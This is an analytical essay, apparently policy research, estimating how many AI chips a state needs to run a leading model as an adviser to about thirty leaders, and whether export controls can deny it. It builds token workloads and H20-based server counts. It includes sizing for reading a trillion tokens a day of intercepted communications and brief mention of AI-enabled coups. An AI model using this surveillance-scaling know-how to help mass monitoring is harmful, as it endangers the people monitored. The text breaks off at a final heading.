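# How much computing power a state's AI advisers need, and whether chip export controls can deny it

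## The claim, and the background needed to test it

Export controls on AI chips are government limits on foreign sales of the specialised processors used to build and run artificial intelligence. The United States has applied them to China since October 2022. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes their purpose as slowing a rival's technological progress, especially in military technology, by denying it the most advanced computing hardware.

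Suppose that a rival state already has the complete file of a leading AI model and can copy it at will. It wants the model to advise only some thirty people, not to serve the public or every civil servant. Those people are the head of government, a few ministers, the military chiefs and the staff who write their papers. A *state advisory AI* is an AI system that advises a small group of national leaders and their staff on strategy, diplomacy, war and economic policy. The rival's opponent controls the supply of the best chips and would like to use that control to stop the rival from running such a system, but it is far from obvious that it can.

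Leaders already use AI in this way on a small scale. The two examples below took very little computing power. In December 2025, President Trump spent hours questioning Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, according to a TIME passage reproduced in Goddard's *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (2026). He asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. An official who was present recalled Grok answering that Maduro was repressive and deeply unpopular, and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. Trump ordered the capture the following month. House Judiciary Democrats (2026) later wrote to ask whether the president had been taking advice from Grok and to insist that the White House keep the records. Staff use can be more routine. EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* (2026) reports that an aide asked ChatGPT to comment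 on a draft speech for the British prime minister. The government said that nobody used the suggestions.

### Weights, tokens, training and inference

A large language model consists mostly of numbers called *weights*, often hundreds of billions of them. RAND, an American research organisation, describes them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. A fairly short program takes in text, converts it to numbers and multiplies those by the weights in a fixed sequence to produce an output. With different weights, the same program would produce different output, or nonsense.

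A model takes in and produces text as *tokens*. A token is a common word or a piece of a longer one, on average roughly three quarters of an English word, so a 1,500-word memo is about 2,000 tokens. Tokens are the natural unit for measuring how much work a model does.

*Training* sets the weights. The model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and the training software then adjusts the weights to make the right token slightly more probable. This is repeated over trillions of tokens. Later rounds of training reward useful answers and sound reasoning. The whole process takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) puts the later rounds alone at about 10<sup>26</sup> operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) for one model in Musk's Grok series.

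*Inference* means running the trained model, whose weights no longer change, to produce output. The model takes in the user's text and calculates how probable each possible next token is. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A long answer therefore takes more computation than a short one, and a thousand answers take about a thousand times as much as one. Larger models generally need more computation per token. Many recent models also write out a long stretch of reasoning before the visible reply, and each token of that reasoning takes as much computation as a token of the reply.

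Ordinary computers can do this arithmetic, but far too slowly for a large model. *AI chips* are high-end data-centre processors that do huge numbers of multiplications at once and have very fast memory attached to hold the weights. Many descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers first designed to draw images on screens. The same chips can usually handle both training and inference, so a control on their sale affects both.

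Chip export controls do not affect training and inference equally. Training happens once, and its result is easy to move. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, said in an interview, ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, that training may take tens of thousands of GPUs but produces a file of a few gigabytes or terabytes. Anyone who obtains the file can skip training but still needs chips for inference.

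The computing power needed to run an AI depends on how many people use it. A single training run takes far more computing power than a single answer, yet Sastry and colleagues found that most of the world's AI computing goes to inference, the work of producing answers. (They cite an older estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload.) Inference takes the larger share because search engines, translation services and chatbots answer millions or billions of people. A state advisory AI has far fewer users.

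### Thirty people, or millions of copies

On an ordinary day the thirty people would mostly ask questions. A minister might ask what a treaty clause commits the country to, or how people in a neighbouring country would react to a tariff. To answer, the model does some reading and writes a page or two. Drafting takes more reading and writing. An official might hand over a stack of cables and ask for four ways of responding to a blockade, with the drawbacks of each. Criticising a plan takes more work still, because the model has to read the whole plan, and perhaps the intelligence behind it, before it can find the weak points.

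The job that needs the most computing power is playing out an opponent's replies. One copy of the model plays the government, another plays its adversary, and they exchange moves for several rounds. Staff may want to run the exercise fifty times with different assumptions to see which outcomes recur. The computing power required depends mostly on the number of runs and very little on how many people read the result.

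Many of the uses of AI that worry governments differ from advice because they depend on how many copies of a model a state can run. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of one very capable model, each working at perhaps ten to a hundred times human speed. A state could use them to read its citizens' communications, design weapons or run propaganda tailored to each person. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how companies could be able to run millions or billions of copies by 2030, and how rulers could replace soldiers and civil servants with them. Since these uses depend on the number of copies, a state with a tenth of the chips can monitor fewer people and replace fewer officials.

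In a short blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia could not make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the GPUs to compete on price. A government that wants the model for its own use does not need to compete on price.

The separation is less clean than it looks, though. Amodei's list of what the country of geniuses might do includes advising a state, a group or an individual on geopolitical strategy, as a "virtual Bismarck". The adviser there is the whole data centre. Forethought likewise imagines one person with millions of systems at work on political strategy. Advising a few people may therefore still take a lot of computing power, and much of the disagreement about chip controls is over whether good advice requires something closer to a small machine or a whole data centre.

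### The claim and the counterclaim

The claim is that chip export controls can do little to stop a rival state from using AI advisers if it already has the model weights. It rests on three premises.

1. Few users means little inference.
2. Little inference means few chips.
3. Export controls limit large quantities of chips better than small ones.

The number of tokens a system handles in a day equals the number of users, times the requests each user makes, times the tokens each request takes. A public service with thirty million daily users has a million times as many users as the advisory group. Even if the advisory system spent a thousand times as many tokens on each request, it would handle only a thousandth as many tokens a day as the public service, assuming users of both made requests at the same rate. But the first premise is only about the number of users. It doesn't limit how many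 requests each user makes or how many tokens each request takes.

The second premise also needs a qualification, because the number of chips required does not fall in proportion to the work. A large model's weights have to be in fast memory before it can produce even one token at a useful speed, and a big enough model will not fit on a single chip. Running such a model therefore takes a minimum number of chips, which is the same for one user as for a roomful. The premise still holds if that minimum is small compared with what a state can obtain.

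The way controls work in practice gives the third premise some support. Heim told ChinaTalk that chip smuggling still happens but that large volumes are much harder to get, so a country might serve one million users instead of ten million. That would badly hurt an industry but would not affect a service for thirty people. Sastry and colleagues call AI hardware detectable because large-scale work takes thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. A few machines in a government basement would not be detectable in this way. They also recommend that regulators leave small-scale computing alone, and acknowledge that dangerous small-scale uses probably call for other measures. However, their example of such a use is specialised military AI. A leading general model serving a handful of people is somewhat different, since it may need the very chips that the controls cover.

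Ord comes closest to stating the claim outright, and also shows its weakness. Ord argues that stolen weights lose much of their value if running the model becomes the main expense, because the thief still has to pay that expense in full. This holds for a thief who wants to serve the model at scale. The effect reverses for a thief who wants high performance on a few tasks, because concentrating computing power on those tasks gets more out of a given model. Ord's example is a person seeking the information needed for a chemical or biological weapon, but a cabinet with a few hard decisions to make also fits.

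The counterclaim is that newer models do more reasoning before each answer, so the computing power used per reply can grow many times over while the number of users stays the same. The best advice may also need heavy search, in which the system generates, simulates and compares a great many candidate plans before recommending one.

Both points concern the last factor in the product, the tokens that each request takes. Heim gave the example of a model that used to answer in one second and now takes ten, during which nobody else can use its processors. Search could multiply the work much further. The forum post *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* concludes that even if a state steals a leading model, the country with more chips and power to run it might have the advantage.

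That conclusion is about relative strength, so it and the claim can both be true. A rival may be able to run a serviceable adviser on a few machines and still have a worse one than an opponent who can use ten thousand times as much computing power on every question. The question of whether controls can *deny* a rival such a system may therefore have a different answer from the question of whether they can keep the rival's system inferior. To answer the second question, an analyst also needs to know how much the advice improves with more computing power.

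### What the claim takes for granted

The claim assumes that the state already has the model's weights. It might have stolen them, downloaded them from a developer that publishes its models, or received them from an ally. The likelihood of each doesn't affect the arithmetic, but it matters greatly for policy, since a government that can keep the weights from a rival has less need to worry about the thirty people. Banerjee observes that stolen weights reveal a model's architecture but little of the research that went into it, so the holder can run the model without necessarily being able to build the next one.

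How good the advice can be is a separate question. Celebrations did break out after Maduro's capture, and Trump reportedly came away thinking Grok ingenious, but one correct guess about an unpopular ruler is weak evidence of strategic judgement. In another case, recounted by House Judiciary Democrats citing CNN, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report about nuclear weapons components, until officials discovered that the report's author had relied on a chatbot that had misidentified the cargo. A model that gives bad advice takes just as many chips to run as one that gives good advice, so quality matters to the calculation only where more computing power might produce better answers.

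The first step in testing the claim is to estimate how many tokens thirty people and their exercises would use in a day. An analyst can convert that figure into a number of chips and compare it with the number a rival can buy, make or smuggle. If the rival has enough for everyday advice, the analyst still has to check the demands that could raise the requirement, first large-scale search and then fine-tuning, the further training that would adapt the acquired model to a government's needs. An acquired model also becomes outdated, and a rival that has to replace it may again need chips in bulk. The analyst needs those answers to judge what the controls would delay and where other measures would be needed.

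## Estimating how much work the advisory system would do

The daily workload is the number of users multiplied by the daily requests per user and the tokens per request. Input and output tokens need separate totals because a chip can read many tokens at once but has to write an answer one token after another, which makes writing slower. Input is everything the model receives, including the question, any attached documents and anything the system looks up. Output is everything the model writes, including reasoning that the user never sees.

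Estimates of the system's work often mistakenly leave out the model's hidden reasoning. If the model wrote 18,000 tokens of reasoning before a 2,000-token memo, an estimate based on the memo's length would include only a tenth of the tokens the model generated.

The estimate needs a *peak load*, the most work the system has to do at any one time, as well as daily totals. Leaders don't spread their questions evenly over the day. If half of a day's requests arrive in one hour, the system has to run at twelve times its average rate for that hour or make people wait. A commercial service can even out demand across millions of customers in different time zones, but a secret system for thirty people can't, so its chips will sit idle for much of the day.

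### Three workloads

The three workloads below are assumptions that range from a modest system to a very large one. The evidence that follows gives some idea of how generous they are.

| Workload | Assumption | Tokens per day |
|---|---|---|
| A: leaders' questions | 20 people make 50 requests each, with 200,000 input and 20,000 output tokens per request | 200 million in, 20 million out |
| B: staff agents | 1,000 agents use up to 30 million tokens each per working day | Up to 30 billion, most of it cached |
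| C: bulk reading of intelligence | A model reads everything the agencies collect | 1 trillion in |

Workload A covers the twenty of the thirty people who put questions to the system themselves. An input of 200,000 tokens is about 150,000 words, the length of a thick book, which is enough for a stack of cables and the background papers. The system would write about 230 tokens a second, averaged over 24 hours. If half the day's requests came in a single hour, it would write about 2,800 tokens a second and read about 28,000 during that hour.

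Workload B is the work of their staff. An *agent* is a model that runs in a loop with access to tools. It reads the task, takes a step such as searching an archive, reads the result and decides what to do next. At every step the model receives the whole record so far. Suppose an agent takes fifty steps and each adds 4,000 tokens to the record. The final record is only 200,000 tokens long, but the inputs to the fifty steps add up to about 5 million tokens.

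Most of those 5 million tokens need little new computation. The software keeps the intermediate results from earlier steps in memory (*caching*), so the model processes only the newest 4,000 tokens at each step. An analyst who assumed that the model reprocessed all the text every time would overstate the computation needed for reading in this example by a factor of about twenty-five. Cached text still takes up memory, though, and the model has to use it when processing each new token.

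Most of this staff work doesn't have to be done immediately, so agents can queue for chips or run overnight. Workload C can also be delayed, so it could run steadily at about 11.6 million tokens a second.

A trillion tokens would cover the messages and transcribed calls of 100 million people, at 7,500 words each. The estimate includes this workload, although it is closer to surveillance than to advice, because a government may want its adviser to draw on everything its agencies collect, and because it is about 4,500 times as large as workload A. The choice of whether to count bulk reading as part of the advisory system therefore affects the estimate more than any other.

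### How many tokens an expert task takes

Until recently, estimates of the number of tokens per task were mostly guesswork. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave five AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. The agents could search the web and write programs, and had no token limit. The per-problem figures below are the paper's totals divided by 50.

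| Model | Problems solved | Tokens per problem | Of which output | Share cached | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 0.75 million | 18,000 | 90% | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 4.2 million | 143,000 | 91% | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 12.1 million | 115,000 | 92% | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 20.5 million | 460,000 | 97% | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 19.4 million | 194,000 | 97% | $6.23 at list prices |

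OpenAI's Astra generated about as much text per problem as workload A allows per request. Workload A would therefore let each of twenty leaders give the system fifty such problems a day, which is surely more than they need.

With a different model the same requests could take far more tokens. DeepSeek's model used 27 times as many tokens as Astra and solved little more than half of the problems. If each of the 1,000 daily requests took as much output as a physics problem took DeepSeek, workload A would produce 460 million output tokens a day instead of 20 million. This matters for a rival state, because DeepSeek and GLM are the two models in the table whose weights anyone can download. (DeepSeek was also the cheapest per problem, which suggests that each of its tokens takes much less computing power. Token counts are a poor way to compare different models.)

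For workload B, 30 million tokens a day would be enough for forty physics problems with Astra, or one and a half with DeepSeek. An older estimate from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in computing, is lower. It is based on tests in which GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in late 2025, used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. That makes 0.8 to 8 million tokens for an eight-hour day. Epoch AI also calculated that a person thinking at 380 words a minute uses about 240,000 tokens in a working day, so models seem to need more tokens than people do for the same work.

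Formal mathematics, in which the model has to write a proof that a computer can check line by line, is more expensive. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports that its own system costs about $29 a problem at list prices. At the average prices per token that Chandra and colleagues paid for Opus and Astra, $29 would buy between 9 and 25 million tokens. The same paper gives a cost of $54 a problem for a rival system, AlephProver, while *h1* (2026) gives about $74 for that system's final result. *h1* warns that published costs are not comparable, because some cover all attempts and others only the successful ones.

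On this evidence, 30 million tokens is a high but not absurd allowance for a day of one agent's work, and an agent could use more. *Beyond the Library* mentions another system, Seed-Prover, which has a budget of ten days on an Nvidia H20 chip for each problem. A thousand tasks a day on that budget would keep 10,000 chips busy, though such a workload is much closer to large-scale search than to ordinary staff work.

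The physics results also improve the estimate of how much of workload B is new computation. If the 30 billion tokens were split in the same proportions as the five models' tokens, between 0.4 and 2.3 billion would be newly read input, between 0.3 and 1 billion would be output, and the rest would be cached input. Chandra and colleagues caution that the split between cached and uncached input depends on conditions at the provider at the time. A small private installation that ran short of memory would have to discard cached results and process the text again.

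There are two reasons to be careful in applying these figures to a government. First, an agent working on a physics problem can stop when it has the answer, but a paper on how to respond to a blockade has no definite answer, and a minister can always ask for another draft. Second, Chandra and colleagues found that current agents are not good at changing direction when a problem turns out to be too hard, so open-ended work may use many tokens on dead ends.

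The second reason is that a secret adviser would probably have no connection to the internet. When Chandra and colleagues ran the same problems with web search switched off, Astra solved almost as many (46 instead of 49) and used about a third fewer tokens. But the models had apparently memorised much of the physics literature. An isolated adviser could not have memorised last week's troop movements, so it would depend on its own government for that kind of information.

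### What governments already use

The US military has published figures on its use of AI, and they show how misleading a count of users can be.

GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's general chatbot platform, open to its 3.5 million personnel since December 2025. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in June that 1.5 million of them were "using AI every day", in the words of the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael. Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026) puts the weekly figure above two million by September. Average use per person was low, at least through May. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) gives a total of 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users by late May, or about 44 prompts per user since launch. *Organization*, from the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO), gives a similar ratio for an earlier date,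 with nearly 40 million prompts from a million users. Workload A assumes much heavier use per person, allowing each leader 50 requests every day.

Those 57 million prompts come to about 350,000 a day. A simple question and answer takes several hundred tokens, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026). At 500 tokens each, the platform would have used about 175 million tokens a day, less than workload A's 220 million. The true figure is probably higher, since users can also upload files and run long research tasks. Still, twenty people working with long documents could plausibly use as many tokens as a million people asking short questions.

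Counts of agents are misleading in the same way. According to DefenseScoop (2026), a Pentagon official said in April that staff had built 100,000 agents in two weeks. In May, the Pentagon's AI chief put the number deployed at over 60,000. Neither number measures how many agents were running at any moment or for how long, whereas the 1,000 agents in workload B work all day.

The US Army's token allowances were much smaller than workload A. Employees received at least 200,000 tokens a month, with more if they ran out, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *The Army Is Burning Through Its AI Tokens*. One request in workload A uses more than 200,000 tokens. The Army offered unlimited tokens in May 2026 and had exhausted the pool by mid-June. Its annual subscription included a pack of 100 million tokens, which workload A would use up in less than half a day. TechRadar's *US Army forced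 to reinstate limits on AI token usage* (2026) describes the pack as enough for 200,000 tokens per employee per month, but over a year it would cover only about forty employees at that rate.

Workload B has a closer match in the Maven Smart System, the software that US commanders use to combine intelligence and plan strikes. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that Maven's use peaked at about 20 billion tokens a day during the 38-day air war against Iran in 2026. Workload B's 30 billion tokens a day would be 50% more than that peak, although the spokesperson did not say how much of Maven's total was cached. Later reports, including WIRED's, treated the peak as the rate for the whole war. Even at that rate, Maven would have used 760 billion tokens over the 38 days, less than workload C would use in one day.

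Demand can also jump in a crisis, as it did during the war. The spokesperson said that Maven's peak daily token use had risen by 4,425 percent, which implies an earlier peak of about 440 million tokens, only twice workload A. The number of users grew far less. *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), testimony to Congress by the Pentagon's AI chief, reports that it quadrupled to over 50,000, with hundreds using the system at once. By September there were over 100,000 users, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). An advisory system with enough capacity for an ordinary week could therefore fall far short in a crisis, when leaders most want it.

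Governments also run these models on isolated networks, as a state adviser would probably require. The US Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* describes plans to put the system on SIPRNET, the military network for secret material, and on more highly classified networks. Stanley describes planned "data centers in a box" that draw up to one megawatt and can work in the field without an outside connection. Secure capacity is scarce even for the Pentagon. At the conference Harper covered, a senior Pentagon research official said computing power was among the department's biggest challenges, partly because it cannot use commercial data centres to train models on classified data.

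Public evidence from China covers installations but not token counts. In February 2025 Shenzhen put the full version of DeepSeek-R1, a leading open model of the time, on its government cloud after tests that simulated peak demand, according to Shenzhen Government Online. The nearby city of Dongguan did the same on Huawei's Ascend hardware, according to *按下政务服务“加速键”,天翼云×DeepSeek赋能东莞智慧政务建设* (2025), an announcement by the supplier, Tianyi Cloud. The model has 671 billion parameters, so a city government was running a very large model on Chinese-made chips, though the announcement does not give their number. These were local projects, and the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, noted at the time that the central government had not said whether it would adopt DeepSeek. National rules followed in October 2025 with the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment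 and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), which encourage lower levels of government to share the systems of higher ones.

Workload C would have equalled nearly all of China's AI use at the beginning of 2025, and about 0.2% of it eighteen months later. Officials quoted by the Fujian provincial government (2026) said that China used just over 1 trillion tokens a day at the start of 2025 and 140 trillion by March 2026. TechNode put the figure above 500 trillion in June. For a state with a small AI industry, workload C would still be disproportionately large compared with everything else the country runs.

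### Filtering bulk intelligence

A state can have a small model read all the text in workload C and its best, larger model read only what the small one flags as important.

The saving depends on the two models' *active parameters*, the weights a model uses to process any one token. Epoch AI estimates about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, so a model with a fiftieth of the active parameters needs about a fiftieth of the arithmetic. Suppose the large model has 100 billion active parameters and the small one has 2 billion. The small model can then read the full trillion tokens with 2% of the arithmetic the large model would need. If it passes 1% of the text to the large model, that adds another 1%. The total is 3%, equivalent to the large model reading 30 billion tokens.

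A stricter filter would reduce the work only a little more. Passing on 0.1% instead of 1% would lower the total from 3% to 2.1%, because the small model would still have to read everything. The stricter filter would also make the system more likely to miss something. A looser filter that passed on 10% would raise the total to 12%.

If the day's trillion tokens make up a billion documents of 1,000 tokens each, and 10,000 of those documents matter, a filter that catches 95% of the ones that matter will miss 500 a day. The filter also passes 10 million documents in all to the large model, and only about one in a thousand of these matters. The large model can sort through the documents it receives, but it can't recover the 500 that the filter missed.

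To check the filter, the large model could reread a random 0.1% of the discarded documents, using about a billion tokens a day. But it would find an important document among them only about once every two days, so it would take weeks to learn whether the filter was losing 500 important documents a day or 1,000.

The misses are also unlikely to be random. A hint that a foreign minister is about to resign may look like gossip until someone reads it beside a second document, and a small model that reads each document separately cannot make the connection. An opponent who knows about the filter can also write messages that look dull. Maven began as a filter of this kind for drone video, which is a fairly favourable case because the military can say in advance what a missile launcher looks like. Stanley recalls analysts who spent sixteen-hour days watching the footage until models could alert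 them when an object of interest appeared. Stanley says that AI is often more accurate than an analyst alone, but gives no miss rates.

A cautious government could keep the discarded text and have the large model search parts of it when a question comes up. Rereading 1% of one day's collection would take 10 billion tokens, about 45 times the daily total of workload A.

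## Turning the work into a number of chips

Three things limit how well a server, meaning one machine with eight AI chips, can run a model. Its memory has to hold the model's weights and the state of every conversation in progress. Its *memory bandwidth*, the rate at which data moves from memory to the processors, limits how fast the model can generate text, and its arithmetic speed limits how fast the model can process input. Memory sets the minimum number of chips, while bandwidth and arithmetic speed determine how many more are needed to handle the workload.

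DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a good example to use here because engineers have published detailed tests of it on a chip that is common in China. It is the larger of two models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2026 for anyone to download. According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of which are active for any one token.

### Fitting the model into memory

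The weights take up as many bytes as there are parameters, times the bytes per parameter. All 1.6 trillion have to be in memory even though the model uses only 3% of them for each token, because the next token may need a different 3%. At two bytes each, a common precision, they would take 3.2 terabytes. DeepSeek stores most of them in half a byte and the rest in one byte, which brings the file down to about 960 gigabytes (GB), according to vLLM's *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, a guide that accompanies a popular program for running models. (The same guide also lists sizes of 865 and 893 GB for different versions.)

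The model's weights are stored in *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), the fast memory attached to each chip. An Nvidia H200 has 141 GB of it, so a server with eight H200s has 1,128 GB, enough to hold the model with about 170 GB left over. vLLM provides settings for running the model on one such server. Eight chips with 96 GB each would have only 768 GB, so a state with those chips would need two servers to run the model at full speed.

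The spare memory holds each conversation's cached results for every token the model has read or written. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates that Kimi K2.6, another large Chinese model, needs 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens. At that rate, one minister's 200,000-token file would take 7 GB, and twenty such files would take 140 GB, nearly all the spare memory on the H200 server.

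DeepSeek reports that the state of a million-token conversation takes a tenth as much memory with V4-Pro as with its previous model. Long conversations still exhaust the memory. In LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro*, a set of tests from August 2026, a single server with 1,128 GB had room for only one conversation of a million tokens. Two servers had room for four, because the model's weights take up the same total space either way, leaving more than twice as much memory for conversations.

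### Reading and writing

Each active parameter takes two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so a model with *N* active parameters needs about 2*N* operations per token. For V4-Pro this comes to 98 billion. The formula leaves out *attention*, the part of the model that relates each token to the earlier ones. Attention takes more work as the text gets longer.

*Prefill* is the stage in which the model reads its input. It can process thousands of input tokens together, so the chips fetch a weight from memory once and then use it thousands of times. The fetching takes hardly any time by comparison, and arithmetic becomes the limit:

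reading speed ≤ peak operations per second ÷ 2*N*

The H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for sale in China under the export rules, can do about 0.3 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second. A server with eight H20s running V4-Pro can therefore process at most about 24,000 input tokens a second. Real systems are much slower, because attention also takes arithmetic and the chips spend time passing results to one another.

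*Decode* is the stage in which the model writes. Each new token depends on the one before, so the chips have to fetch all the active weights again for every token, along with the state of the conversation. With one user, they do very little arithmetic on each weight before they need the next one. Bandwidth is then the limit:

writing speed for one user ≤ bandwidth ÷ bytes fetched per token

The newer version of the H20 moves about 4.8 terabytes a second, or 38 for a server. V4-Pro's active weights take up between 25 and 49 GB, so the ceiling for one user is at least 780 tokens a second, though real systems run far below it. Epoch AI fitted its calculations to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same design as K2.6. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak bandwidth, plus a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step. If every step produced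 one token, that delay alone would limit a user to 200 tokens a second.

Engineers get around some of this with *speculative decoding*. A small, fast model proposes the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The software keeps the proposals up to the first one that fails. The chips fetch the weights once for several tokens instead of once for each, so the user gets text faster. On a pair of H20 servers with a long input, LMSYS recorded 38 tokens a second without the technique and 174 with it.

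A commercial service relies even more on *batching*, writing many users' answers at the same time. The chips fetch a weight once and apply it to every conversation in the batch, so adding users takes little extra time until the chips reach their arithmetic limit. For Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, Epoch AI estimates that this happens at about 870 simultaneous users with 8,000-token inputs, or about 130 with 25,000-token inputs. Twenty leaders are far too few to reach that limit, so most of the chips' arithmetic capacity would sit idle whenever the model was writing.

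### Tests on a restricted chip

LMSYS, the group behind another widely used program for running models, ran its tests with engineers from Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. They used only H20s and tuned the software separately for each kind of work.

| Work | Arrangement | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Two servers, one input of about 260,000 tokens | 8,450 tokens a second per server |
| Writing for many users | Two servers, 256 conversations with inputs of about 4,000 tokens | 4,670 tokens a second per server, or about 36 per user |
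| Writing for one user | One server, one input of about 260,000 tokens | 271 tokens a second |

The reading speed is about 35% of the theoretical maximum of 24,000 tokens per second per server. At that speed, a pair of servers would take about 12 seconds to read a minister's 200,000-token file.

The result for one user is the most surprising. Nvidia's B300 has about 45.6 times the H20's peak arithmetic, in the formats that the two systems used, but the best speed reported for one user on B300s was 383.7 tokens a second, only 1.42 times the H20's. Extra arithmetic barely helps here because V4-Pro, at the H20's 271 tokens a second, needs only about 27 trillion operations a second, roughly 1% of what an H20 server can do. (Checking the small model's rejected proposals raises this to a few per cent.) Extra bandwidth does help, but the B300 has only 1.67 times as much, and bandwidth doesn't shorten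 fixed delays such as the time chips spend communicating.

The comparison isn't controlled. The B300 figure comes from a different test, and 271 was the H20's best result across nine input lengths, while its worst was 183. The inputs were also random text, and the small model's proposals may succeed more or less often on real government papers. But these problems couldn't raise the ratio from 1.42 to anywhere near 45.

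The gap widens with many users, because batching uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle. A B300 can do about 27 times as much arithmetic as an H20 for every byte it fetches, so it can keep adding conversations long after the H20 has reached its limit. In the two-server tests with short inputs, each H20 generated 77 tokens a second with one conversation, 237 with four, 584 with sixteen and 760 with thirty-two. Going from one conversation to four tripled the output, while going from sixteen to thirty-two added only 30%.

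When V4-Pro launched, Nvidia claimed that a rack of GB200s ran it with 30 times the performance per watt of H200s at a similar speed per user. Software for the older chips has improved since then, but the arithmetic gives reason to expect a large advantage at high volume. A company that had to serve millions of people with H20s would be at a severe disadvantage, while a head of government with a server of H20s would wait about 40% longer for the model to write each answer.

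Long inputs reduce a server's output mainly by using up its memory. With one conversation per chip, lengthening the input from 4,000 tokens to a million slowed text generation by only about 12%. But each chip had room for just two conversations of that length instead of thirty-two, and its maximum output fell from 760 tokens a second to 107.

A government that had stolen the weights of an unpublished model might not match these speeds at first. The engineers improved the software to more than double the H20's writing output in one of their set-ups and raise reading speed by about a third at the input length in the table. The government would have to do similar work on an unfamiliar design without the developer's help. LMSYS tested the accuracy of its fastest version on only 1,000 school-level mathematics problems, and it got 95.5% right. That test would reveal a serious fault but not a slight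 loss of quality on hard questions.

### Chips for the three workloads

The number of servers needed is the tokens per second the work requires divided by the tokens per second one server can handle. The table applies the H20 results to the three workloads: A (questions from twenty leaders), B (1,000 staff agents) and C (a trillion tokens a day of collected intelligence).

| Workload | Servers | Chips | What sets the number |
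|---|---|---|---|
| A, spread evenly over the day | 1 | 8 | Memory |
| A, with half the requests in one hour | 6 to 8 | 48 to 64 | Reading speed and spares |
| B, short records | About 5 | 40 | Reading and writing speed |
| B, records of 260,000 tokens | About 10 | 80 | Memory |
| B, records of a million tokens | About 35 | 280 | Memory |
| C, unfiltered | 1,370 | 11,000 | Reading speed |
| C, with a very small model as filter | 41 | 330 | Reading speed |

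On average, workload A uses about a quarter of a server's capacity for reading and a twentieth for writing (nearer a twelfth with long inputs). The state still needs a whole server, because the model won't fit on less. With only one server, the cabinet would also face long delays at busy times. If half the day's requests arrived in one hour, the server would need more than four hours to clear them.

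To keep up during that hour, the system has to read 28,000 tokens and write 2,800 tokens a second. The reading takes 3.3 servers. For writing, a pair of servers in LMSYS's tests produced about 3,400 tokens a second with four long conversations on each chip. Since the tests ran on pairs, a reasonable plan is four servers for reading, two for writing and two as spares. With four long conversations on each chip, a typical 20,000-token answer, most of it hidden reasoning, would take about six minutes to write. One more server reserved for the head of government could produce the same answer in about 75 seconds.

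This estimate overstates the computing needed by treating every input as new. Ministers working on the same crisis would often attach the same papers, and the system could reuse its earlier processing of them. But a government that wanted a second site in case of attack would have to buy everything twice.

The number of servers Workload B needs depends mostly on the mix of tokens in the agents' 30 billion a day. If the mix matches Claude Opus 5.5's in the physics tests by Chandra and colleagues, the agents would newly read about 1.7 billion tokens and write 1 billion, which would take about five servers running day and night. If it matches GLM 5.3's, the work would take fewer than two. Doing all the work in an eight-hour day would triple either number.

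Those figures assume that the agents' records are short. If all 1,000 agents keep records of 260,000 tokens in fast memory at once, holding the records takes eight servers and reading takes another two or three. With million-token records, holding them takes 32 servers and reading takes about three more. Both totals are upper limits, since an agent waiting for a search to finish doesn't have to occupy fast memory. vLLM describes several ways of moving the agent's state to the server's ordinary memory and back. Without the stored results, reading alone would take 41 servers.

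Workload C is on a different scale, because its 11,000 chips would fill a data centre. That estimate assumes each server reads 8,450 tokens a second, the speed LMSYS measured on one very long input. On a 4,000-token input, the same pair of servers read only 3,570 tokens a second each, and at that speed the job would need 26,000 chips. Most intercepted messages are short, but the software can process many together, which should recover much of the lost speed.

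Filtering reduces the chip count most for workload C. A filter with about 1 billion active parameters that passes on 1% of the text would bring the number down to about 330 chips. A more capable filter needs more chips. Using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller of DeepSeek's two models, with 13 billion active parameters, would take about 3,000. A government that wanted V4-Pro to reread 1% of a day's collection within an hour during a crisis would need about 2,600 chips for that hour.

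### A larger model

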